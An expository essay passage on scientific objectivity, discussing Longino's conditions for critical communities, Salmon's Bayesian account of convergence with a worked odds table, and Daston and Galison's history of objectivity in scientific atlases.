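Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, looks for objectivity in the way scientists criticize one another. They need criticism because evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions. Suppose a study finds that heavy coffee drinkers have more heart attacks. This is evidence that coffee harms the heart if coffee drinkers are otherwise like everyone else, but not if they also smoke more. A researcher may not notice such an assumption, especially if all their colleagues share it. Someone with a different point of view is more likely to question it.

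Longino therefore sets four conditions for a community whose agreement can count as knowledge:

- *Forums.* Members have public places in which to criticize evidence, methods and assumptions.
- *Uptake.* The community does more than tolerate criticism, and its beliefs change over time in response.
- *Public standards.* Critics can appeal to standards that the community openly accepts, which make their criticism relevant to its goals.
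- *Equality of intellectual authority.* Agreement results from discussion in which all relevant perspectives have a voice, not from political or economic power.

The last condition forbids a community to exclude a point of view arbitrarily, though it does not give a beginner the same authority as an expert on every question. The Soviet biologists who supported Lysenko broke this condition by relying on political power. Longino does not have to decide who was right about genetics before saying that their agreement was not knowledge.

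In Longino's account, public standards can change too. People criticize one standard by appealing to others that they hold "temporarily constant", much as in Laudan's net-like model. She applies this to Kuhn's list of values. Some feminist scientists and philosophers value novelty over consistency with accepted theories, and prefer theories that recognize many kinds of causes to simpler ones. They argue that researchers developed many accepted theories while excluding women. If such a theory treats men as the normal case, requiring new theories to be consistent with it will preserve the mistake. Longino concludes that consistency and simplicity are not signs of truth in every context. However, Kuhn's list and the feminist list both include agreement with observation, and she considers observations and experiments the grounds for a theory that are hardest to overturn.

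The four conditions themselves need justification. Longino argues that scientists discuss their work to remove individual bias, and that they will fail if discussion merely spreads one person's bias to everyone else. Historians and sociologists could test this claim about means and ends by comparing communities that meet the conditions with those that do not. But they would need a measure of which communities did better, such as the accuracy of their predictions. Longino's account then depends on a standard of success that is not just another product of discussion.

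She could instead define "objective" as surviving such criticism. She would then need no test, but a community that trusts a sacred text more than open debate could reply that it has a different ideal. Ashton makes a related argument against the philosopher Ronald Giere, who compares scientific models to maps. A road map and a geological map can both be accurate, although each leaves out what the other includes. Giere hoped this view would allow for many perspectives without relativism. Ashton thinks it leads to relativism anyway if people can rank perspectives only from within a perspective.

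The means-and-ends justification suits Longino better. Two map-makers with different interests can still discover that a bridge on one of their maps does not exist. A community of astrologers could meet all four conditions, but if it claimed to predict people's careers, it would have to respond to critics who counted its failures. The conditions offer less protection if the astrologers say they only want to comfort their clients, because criticism has to be relevant to a community's goals.

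### Agreement from different starting points

Bayesians find objectivity in the way evidence can bring people with different opinions together, as three strong observations could have done for Galileo and Bellarmine. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, uses this idea to answer Kuhn, who had asked whether all rational scientists use the same algorithm for choosing theories. Salmon suggests that they can share Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising odds, but put different probabilities into it. For two theories *T*₁ and *T*₂ and evidence *E*, the theorem gives

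P(*T*₁ | *E*) / P(*T*₂ | *E*) = [P(*T*₁) / P(*T*₂)] × [P(*E* | *T*₁) / P(*E* | *T*₂)].

The first ratio on the right compares how plausible the theories were before the evidence came in. Salmon thinks scientists use Kuhn's criteria of simplicity and consistency mainly to judge this ratio. The second ratio compares the *likelihoods*, the probabilities each theory gives to the evidence.

Suppose one scientist gives a theory a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 in favor, and another gives it 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. They then see five independent results, each four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Each result multiplies both scientists' odds by 4.

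| Results seen | First scientist | Second scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.991 |

Five results multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. The second scientist ends with odds of 1,024 to 9, so both scientists finish with a probability above 0.99. Someone who began at one in a billion would need 19 such results to pass 0.99. Bayesians say the evidence "washes out" the starting probabilities.

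A simple version of the convergence theorem says that this will happen, with probability 1, as results accumulate without end, under these conditions:

- The true theory is on the scientists' list, and each of them gives it a probability above zero.
- They agree on the likelihoods.
- The results are independent, given any one of the theories, and come from repeating the same kind of experiment.
- Each rival theory gives the possible results different probabilities from those the true theory gives.

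If the conditions hold, the results favour the true theory on average, so their combined effect keeps growing while the effect of the starting opinion stays the same. The theorem does not specify how long the results will take to outweigh that opinion.

A dispute between paradigms can violate the second condition. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, but Tycho Brahe's best observations showed no shift, as anyone would expect if the Earth stood still. Copernicus's followers could explain this only by supposing that the stars were enormously far away. Someone who thought there was an even chance of this would count Tycho's result as 2 to 1 evidence against Copernicus, while someone who gave it a 1% chance would count it as 100 to 1. Salmon thinks astronomers had no reasonable way to settle the matter at the time.

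The scientists can even disagree about which theory the evidence supports. If the second scientist in the table thinks each result is four times more likely when the theory is *false*, the same five results lower that scientist's probability from 0.1 to about 0.0001. The first scientist's probability still rises to 0.9999, so their disagreement grows with more evidence.

Paradigm disputes can also break the first condition, because the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of. In the nineteenth century, physicists debated whether light consists of waves or particles. David Brewster found that some gases absorb light of very precise colours and let neighbouring colours through, which neither theory could explain. Physicists explained it in the twentieth century with quantum theory, which nobody had proposed during the earlier debate. The philosopher Abner Shimony therefore recommended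 keeping a fairly high probability for the *catchall*, the hypothesis that all the theories under discussion are false. But nobody can say how likely a given result would be if the catchall were true, since that depends on theories nobody has proposed yet.

Salmon avoids this problem by comparing only the theories that scientists have. The catchall does not appear in the ratio above, so they can work out that one theory is, say, a hundred times more probable than another. But both theories could still be false, so two scientists who agreed about everything in the ratio might converge on the same wrong theory. Their agreement is evidence of objectivity only if the list of theories is a good one, and criticism from outsiders, which Longino recommends, is one way to lengthen it.

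### Whether objectivity has a date of birth

All four accounts treat objectivity as something scientists should want. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison argue that scientists began to want it only recently. They studied scientific atlases, the collections of pictures from which researchers learn what a skeleton, a snowflake or a flower looks like. According to Zone Books' summary of *Objectivity*, their 2007 book, objectivity emerged in the sciences in the middle of the nineteenth century and differs from two other ideals:

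- *Truth-to-nature*: the illustrator draws an ideal or typical specimen and leaves out the accidents of any particular one.
- *Objectivity*: the scientist keeps personal choices out of the picture, if possible by letting a machine make it.
- *Trained judgment*: an expert interprets the picture and decides which features matter.

Daston and Galison open with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes made by falling drops. He saw each splash for an instant, by the light of a spark, and drew it as perfectly symmetrical. When he photographed splashes in the 1890s, they turned out to be irregular. His earlier notes had recorded irregular splashes too, but he had treated them as defects and published the symmetrical ones.

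Daston and Galison, quoted by the Dynamist Blog, write that machines offered "freedom from will" to scientists who no longer trusted themselves not to interfere. Objectivity in this sense is an "epistemic virtue", which American Scientist's favourable review of their book *Objectivity* explains as a moral attribute of the people who make knowledge. They do not think that each ideal abolished the one before. A botanist today may still prefer a drawing of a typical flower to a photograph of a damaged one. Switzer, reviewing the same book, takes them to be contrasting their history with Kuhn's, in which a new paradigm replaces the old one.

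If Daston and Galison are right, objectivity is an epistemic standard that scientists adopted at a particular time. A critic can answer that only one version of objectivity is that recent. The investigators who blindfolded people in 1784 to test Mesmer's claims wanted to keep expectations from affecting the result, decades before the atlas-makers turned to cameras. Atlases also show only how scientists made pictures, and astronomers or mathematicians may have guarded against bias in other ways. Daston and Galison could reply that the new ideal was for scientists to restrain their own will, which is different from blindfolding a patient.

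That reply lets them keep their date, but less follows from the date as a result. A standard can be new and still be a better way to get something people already wanted. Worthington had always wanted to know what a splash looks like, and the camera showed him that he had been leaving out part of the answer. Scientists later turned to trained judgment because an untouched image can be hard to read. In a modern drug trial, a machine takes the X-ray, and a radiologist trained to recognize tumours measures the tumour without being told which patients received the drug.
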